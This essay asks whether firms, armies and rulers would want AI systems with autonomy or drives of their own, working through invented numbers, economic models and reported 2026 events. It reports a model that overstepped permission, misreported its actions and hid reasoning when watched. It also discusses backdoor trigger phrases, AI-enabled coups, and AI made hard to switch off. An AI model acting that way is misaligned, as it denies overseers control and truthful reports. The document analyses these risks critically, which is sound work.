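Some invented numbers show how the trade-off could work. Let *a* be the amount of agency in a system, from 0 for software that only answers questions to 1 for software that will use any means it can find. The buyer gets a benefit of 10*a*. He also suffers harm of 8*a*<sup>2</sup>, which starts small and grows quickly as the software takes more liberties. He wants the largest possible value of

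10*a* − 8*a*<sup>2</sup>

This is at *a* = 10/16, or about 0.63, where he gains 3.1.

Some of the harm falls on other people, such as the workers at a foundry that the software has squeezed too hard. If their loss is 4*a*<sup>2</sup>, the best level of agency for everyone together is 10/24, or about 0.42. Grace likewise argues that buyers will probably choose more agency than is good for society, though not necessarily a very high degree of it.

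Suppose developers get better at alignment, and the buyer's harm falls to 5*a*<sup>2</sup>. His best choice rises to 1, the most agentic system on offer, and his gain rises to 5. But if the harm to others is still 4*a*<sup>2</sup>, their loss rises from about 1.6 to 4, and the total gain to everyone falls from about 1.6 to 1. Making software safer for its owner can make people worse off overall, because the owner responds by giving it more freedom. The result would be different if better alignment also protected the foundry's workers, as it might if developers taught the software to respect other people's interests.

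So the middle level isn't a natural resting place. Buyers stay there only as long as extra agency hurts *them*.

Treating agency as one quantity also hides the most important distinction here, between pursuing the firm's goals independently and acting against its instructions. An AI would count as having higher *a* if it worked all night without supervision, tried a fifth supplier after four had refused, or kept buying castings after the director had cancelled the order. The firm would pay for the first two behaviours. If the third brings only harm, the firm would want none of it, however much it wanted of the others.

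### The cost of checking

A buyer can only make this choice well if he knows what the software is doing, and finding out costs money. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap, people's capacity to check the work becomes the main limit on what firms can get from it. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of mental work.) In their model the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows. The cost of checking it is

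cost to verify = wage × delay / experience

Here, delay is the time it takes to find out whether the result was right, and experience is what the checker has accumulated so far. If a misread invoice is discovered after a day and a bad contract after a year, the contract costs 365 times as much for the same checker to verify.

Catalini and colleagues get the factor of 365 by counting the whole period in which the checker is answerable for an undiscovered mistake, not just the time spent reading the contract. That seems too pessimistic for many contracts, since a good lawyer can find most of the faults in an afternoon. They partly allow for this, because an experienced checker can foresee results instead of waiting for them, but experienced checkers also charge more.

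A firm will automate a task if the software costs less than a person, and check the result if checking costs less than it is prepared to spend. Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones on this basis, here with invented examples from the pump manufacturer:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: matching invoices | Runaway Risk Zone: planning which suppliers to rely on for ten years |
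| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a cracked mould by hand | Pure Tacit Zone: judging whether the foundry's new owner will keep his word |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms may find it profitable to use AI without checking it. A firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the damage. Suppose checking an order takes £80 of the director's time and catches every mistake. One order in a hundred contains a mistake that does £12,000 of damage, of which £5,000 falls on the firm and the rest on its suppliers and customers. An unchecked order costs the firm £50 on average, so the director saves money by not checking, even though the average total damage is £120. If the law made the firm pay for all the damage, he would go back to checking. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules for this reason.

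The amount of unchecked work can grow much faster than the amount of AI. In their model, the quantity of work that goes towards something other than what people intended is

misdirected work = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share people can check) × total AI work

Suppose the manufacturer uses 1,000 hours of AI work a week, its staff can check 700 of them, and a tenth of the unchecked hours are misdirected. The firm then gets 30 misdirected hours a week. If it buys ten times as much AI work and its staff can still check only 700 hours, that rises to 930.

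Hiring more checkers may get harder over time, because people learn to check purchasing by doing it, and a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer people. It could have one AI system check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that both may miss the same errors, leaving the firm more confident but no safer.

They also argue that people first adopted the AI products whose output was easiest to check. A user can judge a chatbot's answer, a picture or a few lines of code within seconds. Long assignments, which save the most labour, are much harder to judge.

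A director who can't inspect the software's work should, if anything, prefer software that does one thing and stops, so high checking costs give firms no reason to want AI with drives. But they also make the director less likely to notice if the software does more than that. Catalini and colleagues expect that AI systems could develop preferences nobody programmed in exactly the areas where checking is too expensive.

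### Employing an agent with unknown aims

Economists usually study an employee by asking what she wants and how her pay affects what she does. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh argue that this approach is hard to apply to AI agents, because developers train them to optimise but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Hadfield and Koh compare the reward in training to an employment contract, since neither can cover every situation. People fill the gaps in a contract with shared norms, but nobody can be sure how an AI agent will fill the gaps in its reward.

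They also point out that AI agents could be easier to employ in one respect. Most people dislike work to some degree, and a firm can't watch its staff all day, which is partly why it looks for people who care about their jobs and pays bonuses to those who need persuading. Developers can, at least in principle, design AI agents with no wish to shirk. This removes much of the reason to want ambition in an employee, since an ambitious purchasing manager is valuable largely because she keeps chasing the castings when nobody is watching. Software can keep chasing them because its scaffold runs it in a loop until the task is done.

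Negotiation may be the job where a firm would be most willing to pay for something like a drive. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that it can help to send a negotiator whose incentives differ from your own. The best choice is often someone less desperate to reach a deal. It is hard to find a human with exactly the right amount of stubbornness, but a firm may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely.

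Suppose the foundry would accept any price above £90 for a casting, and the pump manufacturer would pay up to £110. The manufacturer sends software that rejects any price above £95. If the foundry believes that nobody can overrule the software, it does best to accept £95. If it believes that the director will give way by Friday, it will wait. The limit is useful only because the firm can't withdraw it. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom. If the foundry sends software that rejects any price below £105, the two programs will never agree, and both firms will lose a deal that would have suited them.

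The manufacturer still doesn't need software that cares about low prices in general. It could lock its price limit until the negotiation ends and have the software match invoices the next morning. But a goal is an assignment rather than a drive because the buyer can change it, and bargaining gives buyers a reason to give up that power for a while.

### What workers say they want

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about tasks from their own occupations. For 46.1 per cent of the 844 tasks, workers were on average positive about having AI do the whole task, even after considering job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. The usual reason was to free time for more valuable work.

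The researchers also asked workers how much human involvement each task needed, from H1, where AI does everything, to H5, where AI can't function without continuous human involvement. Workers most often chose H3, an equal partnership, which was the top choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. When 52 AI experts rated the same tasks, they chose the same level as the workers for only 26.9 per cent of them. For 47.5 per cent, the workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

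Some of that gap probably comes from fear of losing work, and some from distrust. When the researchers asked workers how they imagined using AI, 28 per cent expressed fears or other negative feelings, and 45 per cent of that group doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable. Better systems could ease the distrust but would give workers more reason to fear losing their jobs. The workers answered between January and May 2025, before many of the systems now on sale were released, so their view of what AI can do is out of date.

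Workers don't usually decide what their employers buy, and software companies don't seem to follow workers' wishes closely. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products could do. Of these matches, 41 per cent were to tasks that workers had little desire to automate. That fits the prediction from Ide and Talamàs's model that the people who gain from autonomous AI often won't be those whose work it does.

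Some of the clearest evidence from 2026 comes from AI developers using their own products. Anthropic and OpenAI understand the technology as well as anyone and have strong reasons to speed up their research. Yet people still supervise the research that Claude leads at Anthropic and set the priorities for OpenAI's automated intern. Both companies let their systems decide much more about how to do the work than about what to work on.

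### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to sell a model that was more persistent but less obedient. It had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had built it to handle difficult work from start to finish with little human interaction. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the release.

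Customers would certainly notice one improvement in the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where an AI stops short of finishing a task. But it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, and in some cases it used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was also worse than its predecessor at reporting what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation.

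For a firm like the pump manufacturer, the bad reporting might be the most expensive fault. If the software exceeds the freight limit and reports it, the director can cancel the flight and tighten the instructions. If it might have exceeded the limit without reporting it, he has to check every order and loses much of the time the software saved him.

The decision is only indirect evidence of what customers want. OpenAI made it after a summer of incidents with its agents, when AI companies were under growing scrutiny. Some customers might have bought the model anyway, and a developer with less to lose might have sold it to them. The reported faults also don't establish that the model had a drive of its own. A system that continues a task without permission may just be taking its assignment too far, as most of the agents in AISI's exercise probably were.

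OpenAI treated the persistence as an improvement and the overstepping as a defect, as one would expect if firms want autonomous systems that don't set their own limits. But Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, and OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the decline. If the same training produces both persistence and overstepping, a firm will have to decide how much overstepping to accept for the sake of finished work. A firm that is losing customers to a less cautious rival may accept a lot.

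## What do governments, armies and rulers want?

Rulers can lose more than firms when those who serve them exceed their authority. The pump manufacturer may lose money and suppliers if its software does this, but a ruler may lose the country if the army does. A general who needs no orders can win a battle before his king hears about it, but if he also has plans of his own, he can march on the capital. AI might give rulers servants that act without orders and never plot against them. Whether rulers would also want AI to have drives of its own depends on whom they fear most.

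### Weapons that lose contact

Armies have reason to want systems that can act alone, because an enemy can cut them off from their operators. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes ten minutes to reach a radar station 30 kilometres away. If the enemy jams its radio link after two minutes, the drone has no operator for the other eight. The army still wants the drone to find the radar, even if someone has moved it, and to avoid a missile battery that wasn't on the map.

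All of this belongs on the third rung, except that nobody can withdraw the goal during those eight minutes. If the two sides agree a ceasefire in the fifth minute, the drone will attack anyway. The operator can reduce this risk by setting limits in the original order, such as a search area, a rule to attack only radars, and a time to turn back, when the goal expires even if nobody can reach the drone.

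US policy takes a similar approach. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve every shot. But a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. A weapon with a lasting drive to destroy radars would probably break that rule.

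Recent military use of AI has emphasised speed. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that AI was helping US forces identify potential targets rapidly in the war with Iran. The military said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). How much control this gives them depends partly on how long they have for each decision. An officer who checks 40 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each, while one who checks 400 has 72 seconds. At the faster pace, the software may in effect be choosing many of the targets, though it has no aim beyond proposing them.

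### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over what the military could do with Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

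In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in all of the department's contracts for AI services. At the end of February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's objections were partly about competence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Claude would then be going too far in pursuing its assignment, much as the agents did in the AI Security Institute's security exercise.

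In Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s Soul Creates a Supply Chain Risk*, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, objects to a policy preference "baked into the model" through its constitution. The constitution describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have.

Two courts disagreed about how far Anthropic could enforce its limits. The California court found that the two disputed restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new model before using it. In August, the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

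In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to restrictions encoded in Claude that had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. The dissenting judge argued that Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and hadn't been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

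The majority's worry has some basis, since a model that nobody can alter after delivery may still have a tendency to refuse that the tests missed. But any supplier's model could have this problem. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

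The blacklisting is weak evidence of what the department wants from AI, because the California court found that the government was retaliating against a critic. Hegseth's January order is better evidence, because it applies to every supplier. The order suggests that the department wants AI with fewer scruples than some developers would build in, and wants the law and its own commanders to set the limits. It doesn't suggest that the department wants AI with goals of its own. Michael objected to preferences that came from outside the chain of command, and preferences that a model had developed by itself would also come from outside it.

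A scruple resembles a drive in that it persists across tasks and can override an instruction. But *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* distinguishes a motivation to reject certain actions from a motivation to bring about some long-term outcome. A model with the first kind might refuse to choose human targets and do nothing more, so the army could give the job to a person. A model with a long-term goal of preventing deaths might also sabotage that person's weapon, which makes it much more dangerous to the army.

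### Servants who can't refuse

Some rulers may want AI without scruples to use against their own people or rivals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks. In their summary, *AI-enabled coups*, they name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt this, and say it could happen even in an established democracy.

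Even dictators depend on other people. An army needs soldiers and a government needs civil servants, any of whom might refuse an order or warn somebody. A leader who replaced them with AI loyal only to him would no longer face that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues also warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to the abilities most useful in a coup.

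Some invented numbers show how much difference replacing people could make. Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 officers and officials, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them go along with it is

0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12

If the leader replaces 15 of them with AI that always obeys him, only five people can still refuse, and the chance rises to 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent.

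The replacements could also make a coup harder. Fifteen copies of a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would all refuse, while some of 15 frightened officials might obey. So whoever decides how to train the model has a lot of influence over whether a coup can succeed.

A leader planning a coup doesn't need AI with drives of its own. Software on the third rung would be enough, as long as it had no scruples about carrying out his assignments. An obedient AI could therefore help with a coup, which is a problem for people who hope to make AI safe by making it obedient. Wilbin summarises a proposal called Corrigibility as a Singular Target, under which developers would train an AI to have only one goal, obeying the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways. A second goal, such as curing cancer, could give the AI reasons to resist them. The proposal would remove that source of unwanted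 drives, but if the people in charge were planning a coup, others might want the AI to have a reason to resist.

### Hidden loyalty

A secret loyalty may or may not be a drive. In a simple version, a plotter secretly sets up an army's planning software to obey whoever sends it a message containing a certain phrase. Until such a message arrives, the software does its job normally and pursues nothing on the plotter's behalf.

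The plotter has to get that message through at the right moment, so he might prefer software that looks for opportunities on its own. For example, it could detect that loyal units were far from the capital and delay a report that would bring them back. This software would be on the fourth rung, or on the fifth if it also gathered influence without being asked.

Independence would make the software more useful to the plotter but more dangerous to him. He can't rehearse a coup openly to see what the software would do with power. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone attempting an AI-enabled coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because he would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. A careful plotter would therefore choose the secret phrase, though not all plotters are careful.

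Officials already worry about hidden instructions. Michael said on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it ineffective for the military, according to Fortune. The department's tests compare a model's responses to realistic prompts with those of earlier models and people. Such tests could find a general tendency to refuse, but would probably miss instructions triggered by a secret phrase. If the phrase were four words picked at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> possibilities, and a tester who tried a million of them would have a one in ten billion chance of finding it.

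### What official documents ask for

Governments that write rules for AI mostly ask for it to remain controllable. Once the relevant rules in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply, developers will have to design "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select staff, so that human overseers can override their output and stop them. China's ethical norms of 2021 call for AI to remain under human control at all times and for people to be able to suspend it at any time. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

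These statements are some evidence that governments don't want AI that resists being stopped. But endorsing human control in principle is easy, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built only for military use, where governments may be most tempted to give up that control.

"Human control" also doesn't specify which humans are in control. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A chatbot that follows these rules has to refuse some requests, so it has standing limits that its users can't remove. The government wants the chatbot to be obedient, but to put these rules ahead of its users' requests.

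Other governments could seek similar influence through AI constitutions. Lawfare identifies these documents, written mostly by employees of AI companies, as one way for governments to intervene in the choice of a model's values. A government that objected to a company's preferences in a model might still want to add its own.

### Loyalty that resists orders

The best reason for governments to want AI with a goal that resists instructions is loyalty. An army would like a stolen drone to disobey the thief, and its intelligence software to disobey an officer who has taken a bribe. It might also want both to disobey rebels who captured headquarters and issued orders in the commander's name. A loyal soldier would stay loyal even if his captors told him not to, and an AI that was loyal in the same way would have a drive of its own.

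Ordinary security measures can provide much of the same protection. To protect the drone from theft, engineers can make it accept only orders with a digital signature, which the sender creates with a secret key. The software that checks signatures can be simple enough for engineers to inspect, unlike a motive inside a trained network. A thief who copied the drone's software might be able to remove the check, but he might also be able to retrain the model until it was no longer loyal.

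Bribery is harder to deal with, because a corrupt officer has a real key. The army can require signatures from two officers. If one officer in 50 would sell his key, the chance that two picked at random would both sell is one in 2,500, provided they decide independently. The army can also have the software hold any very unusual order, such as one to shell its own barracks, until a third officer confirms it. A loyal AI might notice subtler signs of treachery. But because it would have ends of its own, a briber could offer to help with them.

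A change of command is different, because the ruler may not want the same thing as the state. In a country that holds elections, the state needs its systems to obey a new defence minister on the day she takes office. Software that stayed loyal to her predecessor would be defective. Officials can establish from the law who holds the office and transfer the keys to that person. The arrangement also works with human officers who are loyal to the constitution rather than to a particular minister.

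A ruler who has lost an election and refuses to leave wants the opposite. He could keep the only key himself, but then anyone who captured him could force him to use it. An AI that cared about his interests and could judge whether he was speaking freely might protect him better. This gives him a real reason to want an AI with a drive of its own, but the risk is large. If he later decided to resign, the AI might conclude that someone had threatened him and keep fighting.

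### Three reasons for giving AI fixed goals

One reader of Rohin Shah's discussion of goal-directed AI replied with three more reasons for building it, all of which seem to apply more to governments than to firms. The reader thought people might be forced to build such AI unless they found another way to get the same benefits.

The first reason is to protect against corrupted values. If an AI takes its goals from people, anyone who manipulates those people also redirects the AI. If a foreign propaganda campaign gradually persuaded a country's leaders to persecute a minority, an AI that obeyed them would help, while one with fixed goals might refuse.

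Shah read this as an argument for locking in a set of values. The reader answered that an AI could in principle guard against corruption without locking anything in, but doubted that the method they had in mind was feasible. Shah also asked where the fixed values would come from, since the people who wrote them down would have human flaws too. The reader suggested an idealised version of humans or an explicit list of values, and admitted that both options had problems. Shah replied that a list would help only if people were better at stating their values than at acting on them, which he thought was true in only some settings.

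People often write rights into national constitutions in calm times partly because they expect to be tempted to violate them in frightening ones. But most constitutions can be amended by a slow procedure. A country could likewise require a two-thirds vote and a six-month delay before anyone changed the basic instructions of its military AI. The AI would resist a sudden change but accept a lawful one, so its goal would still be an assignment rather than a drive of its own.

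The second reason is cooperation. A group of people could build an AI whose goals combine their own, check that it has those goals, and let it act for all of them. The reader thought this could make the group richer or stronger in war, and that others might have to do the same to compete.

For example, two countries might share a dam that one uses for irrigation and the other for electricity. They agree on an AI that maximises 0.6 times the first country's benefit plus 0.4 times the second's. A plan for releasing water that gives them benefits of 10 and 2 scores 6.8. A plan that gives them 7 and 8 scores 7.4, so the AI chooses that one. The arrangement would fail if either country could secretly change the 0.4 to 0.1.

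The AI's goal therefore has to be protected from changes by either country alone, but it doesn't have to be protected from changes they make together. They could lock the weights so that any change needed a key from each. They could also write a treaty and hire human engineers to carry it out, as countries did before AI, though an AI might settle disputes faster. Checking that the AI has the agreed goals is harder. The formula is easy to read, but a trained network may have learned a different goal, and a lasting drive would make that mistake harder to correct.

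The third reason is that people might trust an AI more if it had explicit values they could verify than if a distant stranger controlled it. A small country that ran its hospitals on a foreign company's AI might well feel this way, because the company's owners could change or a foreign government could pressure them.

Shah thought this was really an argument for interpretability, the ability to see what is happening inside a system. The reader partly agreed but thought the difficulty of producing trustworthy human overseers was a bigger problem, since seeing into an overseer's mind might only show us why we shouldn't trust them.

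That is a good argument against letting one person control a powerful AI, but the small country could get much of the protection it wants by limiting what the AI may do. It could run its own copy, keep the keys and require the AI to refuse certain orders from anyone. Courts could punish officials who tried to evade those limits. None of this requires the AI to pursue a long-term goal, and verifying that it has the right goal would be at least as hard as verifying that it respects the limits.

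Keys, laws and amendment procedures won't satisfy a ruler who wants his aims to bind his successors for good, because they all leave somebody able to change the AI's goal eventually. He can't give instructions after his death, so he would need an AI that kept his goal as its own and protected it from change. He would also have to get the goal right the first time, because such an AI might try to stop him from changing it too.

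## Would driven systems be built even if most buyers did not want them?

Most firms and governments have good reasons to prefer AI that drops a goal when they withdraw it. A ruler who wants AI to keep pursuing his goal after his death is an exception. But even buyers who don't want driven AI might end up with it. Competition could push them into using it, or a few developers could give AI drives on purpose.

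### Why nobody wants to hold back first

Gwern calls the use of tool AI alone a "highly unstable equilibrium". Suppose ten pump makers agree that a person will approve every order their software proposes. A firm that drops this step works faster and takes £50,000 of business a year from the others, but loses £20,000 a year to bad orders. If the others keep the step, the firm gains £30,000 a year by dropping it. If the others have all dropped it, the firm loses £50,000 a year by keeping it and £20,000 by dropping it. Each firm therefore does better without the step whatever the others do, but once all ten have dropped it, none has gained any business and each is £20,000 a year worse off than at the start.

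Firms differ in how much of each decision they leave to people, and customers buy from whichever is quicker or cheaper. Gwern adds that people have different preferences, so some will inevitably choose agents. People can also lose control without choosing to give it up. He reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the workload was leading pilots to approve decisions without properly reviewing them.

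All this favours autonomy, but it would favour drives only if they were profitable too. Suppose the ten firms also agree not to use software that keeps buying castings after the director has cancelled the order. A firm that breaks this agreement gets castings it doesn't need and wins no customers, so it has no reason to break it. It would have a reason if the fastest software also had this fault, and OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that persistence and overstepping can occur in the same model.

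AI developers are in much the same position as the pump makers. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that whenever one company holds back a model, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers with a better one. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

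### When the best plan is an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool's own advice could turn it into an agent. Suppose the production director asks a tool for the best way to save money on castings over the next year, using only what the firm already has. If a buyer follows the tool's weekly advice, the firm saves £40,000. If the firm gives the tool an email account and a budget and lets it act, it saves £90,000. The tool therefore recommends the second plan. Armstrong points out that the tool is one of its owner's resources, and argues that such plans work better the smarter the tool is. The plan needn't mention an agent openly. It might just have people consult the tool often and always do what it recommends.

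Here the plans vary, the tool's scoring selects one, and a person decides whether to carry it out. The result is autonomy, because the new agent pursues the goal the director typed in. But suppose a third plan makes the agent impossible to cancel. If the tool scores plans only on the money saved on castings, this one scores slightly higher because the director can't interrupt the savings. If the plan were approved, the firm would have an agent whose goal nobody could withdraw.

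A commenter objected that tools are passive, so a tool told to do a finite task and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. The reply was that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest one that turns it into an agent. The person directing the tool could reject the plan if he understood it, but he would be more likely to miss the problem in a long plan that produced an agent as a side effect.

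The discussion also acknowledges that the argument works in a toy example but may not be relevant to real systems. So far, developers have built agents because customers wanted them, not because a tool persuaded them to. Another commenter came closer to what happened by asking how to stop people from making a tool more agent-like when each small step seems like a good idea at the time.

### Natural selection among AI systems

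Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more broadly that competition will subject AI agents to natural selection. Selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three conditions because they will differ in their goals and planning ability, developers will base new versions on old ones, and firms will copy whatever works.

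Suppose 100 firms use purchasing software. Half have a version that is easy to switch off, and half have one so entangled in daily work that it is a nuisance to remove. Each year, the number of copies of the easy version falls by a fifth, while the number of copies of the entangled version grows by a fifth. The entangled version's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent in the first year and to 69 per cent in the second.

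Biologists describe this process with the Price equation. If copies inherit the trait exactly, then

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Here *z* is 1 for an entangled copy and 0 for an easy one, *w* is the number of copies each copy leaves a year later, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much *z* and *w* rise together. In the first year the covariance is 0.1 and the average *w* is 1, so the share of entangled copies rises by 0.1.

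Hendrycks thinks selection will favour "selfish" AI, meaning AI whose behaviour spreads its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. He expects an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that never breaks the law, because it has more options. He also expects agents to survive longer if they gain influence or make their owners reluctant to switch them off.

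This definition covers much more than drives. Hendrycks says that an AI which automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a human is. By that standard, invoice software on the second rung of the ladder could be selfish. He also says that selfish agents don't always seek power or preserve themselves, since doing so can sometimes make them less successful at spreading. So even if selection favours selfish AI in his sense, it may not favour AI with drives.

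### Who does the selecting?

People choose which AI systems to copy, as farmers choose which cattle to breed. Thousands of years of breeding have made cattle calmer, and human selection would probably also favor docile AI systems over ones that try to take control.

Hendrycks replies that people have less choice than they seem to. A company that wants to survive picks the AI that keeps it competitive, and he sees little difference between this and natural selection. He is right that competition limits the choice, but we can't tell from that which traits will succeed. A purchasing director who noticed that his software was making itself hard to remove would have a good reason to change supplier. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, Microsoft prevented people from removing Internet Explorer, but they still stopped using it when it became slow and unreliable.

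Buyers can't select against a trait they don't notice, though. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though its testers had been unable to judge how safe it was. Buyers may also tolerate traits that harm only other people, such as a willingness to break the law discreetly.

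They may even like some of the traits that worry Hendrycks. He expects people to protect AI that is charming or that pleads not to be switched off. Something like this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and users who had grown attached to it protested. OpenAI responded by restoring it for paying customers within days, but still retired it from ChatGPT the following February.

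Inheritance is a weaker part of the analogy. If the pump manufacturer's software made itself indispensable, the firm would keep it, but its developer might train the next model without using any record of what it had done. The trait would spread only if the developer trained on such records or reused whatever had produced the trait. Hendrycks points out that developers do reuse data, designs and training environments. But most customers choose among models from a small number of companies, so there are fewer variants to select from than there are among animals. That could change if agents start to customise themselves or design their successors with little supervision.

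Competition among AI systems could therefore produce drives as well as autonomy, especially where people enjoy a trait, can't see it, or aren't the ones it harms. But competition doesn't make drives inevitable, because most buyers and developers still have reasons to remove the ones they find.

### Motives built in on purpose

Some researchers want AI to have drives. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a system that would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then choose the actions with the lowest expected cost. Designers would fix one part of this cost, which he called the intrinsic cost, and learning couldn't change it. He compared it to pain, pleasure and hunger, and suggested that designers could use it to make a robot curious or motivate it to interact with people.

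These would be drives, since they would affect every task and the user's instructions couldn't remove them. They wouldn't necessarily make the system seek power. LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable partly so that the system couldn't learn to depart from the behaviour its designers intended. But a mistake in the cost would also persist across tasks. A robot rewarded for keeping its battery full might leave a customer's job half finished to recharge.

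Companion apps serve a different demand, since a customer may want a companion that seems to miss him and to have plans of its own. The developer can provide this without giving the companion a drive, by writing a description of the character and having ordinary software send a message when the customer has been silent for, say, three days. If the developer changes the description, the companion's apparent wishes change too.

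The same product could acquire a drive if the developer trained it on how long people kept talking. It might learn to prolong every conversation, whatever character it was playing. The customer would have paid for a character that only pretended to want his company, but the product would actually tend to take up his time. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that humanlike systems can lead to addiction, over-reliance and emotional entanglement.

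In an August 2025 essay on what he called seemingly conscious AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, argued against building such systems. He listed intrinsic motivation among the features that could make an AI appear conscious, alongside memory, personality and claims about its own experience. He thought someone would have to engineer this combination deliberately, but could do so largely with existing models, prompts and ordinary code. He wanted companies to build AI that helps people without presenting itself as a person.

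### Is a trained character a drive?

Developers also disagree about whether general-purpose models should have values of their own. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude describes values the company hopes Claude will hold as its own, such as honesty and care for the people it deals with. Anthropic considered training an AI to care only about following outside directions, and accepted that such an AI would be less likely to resist human control on the basis of its own values. But the company worried that the AI would have no other ethics to fall back on if it ever stopped obeying, and that training for obedience and indifference might have bad effects on the rest of its behaviour.

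OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, takes nearly the opposite approach to goals. It tells models to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions and the spec itself, and not to pursue self-preservation, avoid shutdown or gather resources as ends in themselves. The spec still gives models standing rules and a manner of speaking, so a model can have a character without these goals.

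Whether a character trait is a drive depends on what it leads the system to do. Honest purchasing software tells the foundry the truth but doesn't try to make other firms honest, so its honesty is a limit on how it does its work. Software that cares about the production director's health is closer to having a drive. If it notices him approving orders at two in the morning, it might mention this and go back to the invoices, or it might cancel his morning meetings without asking. If it cancels the meetings, it is using its position to pursue a goal that nobody assigned.

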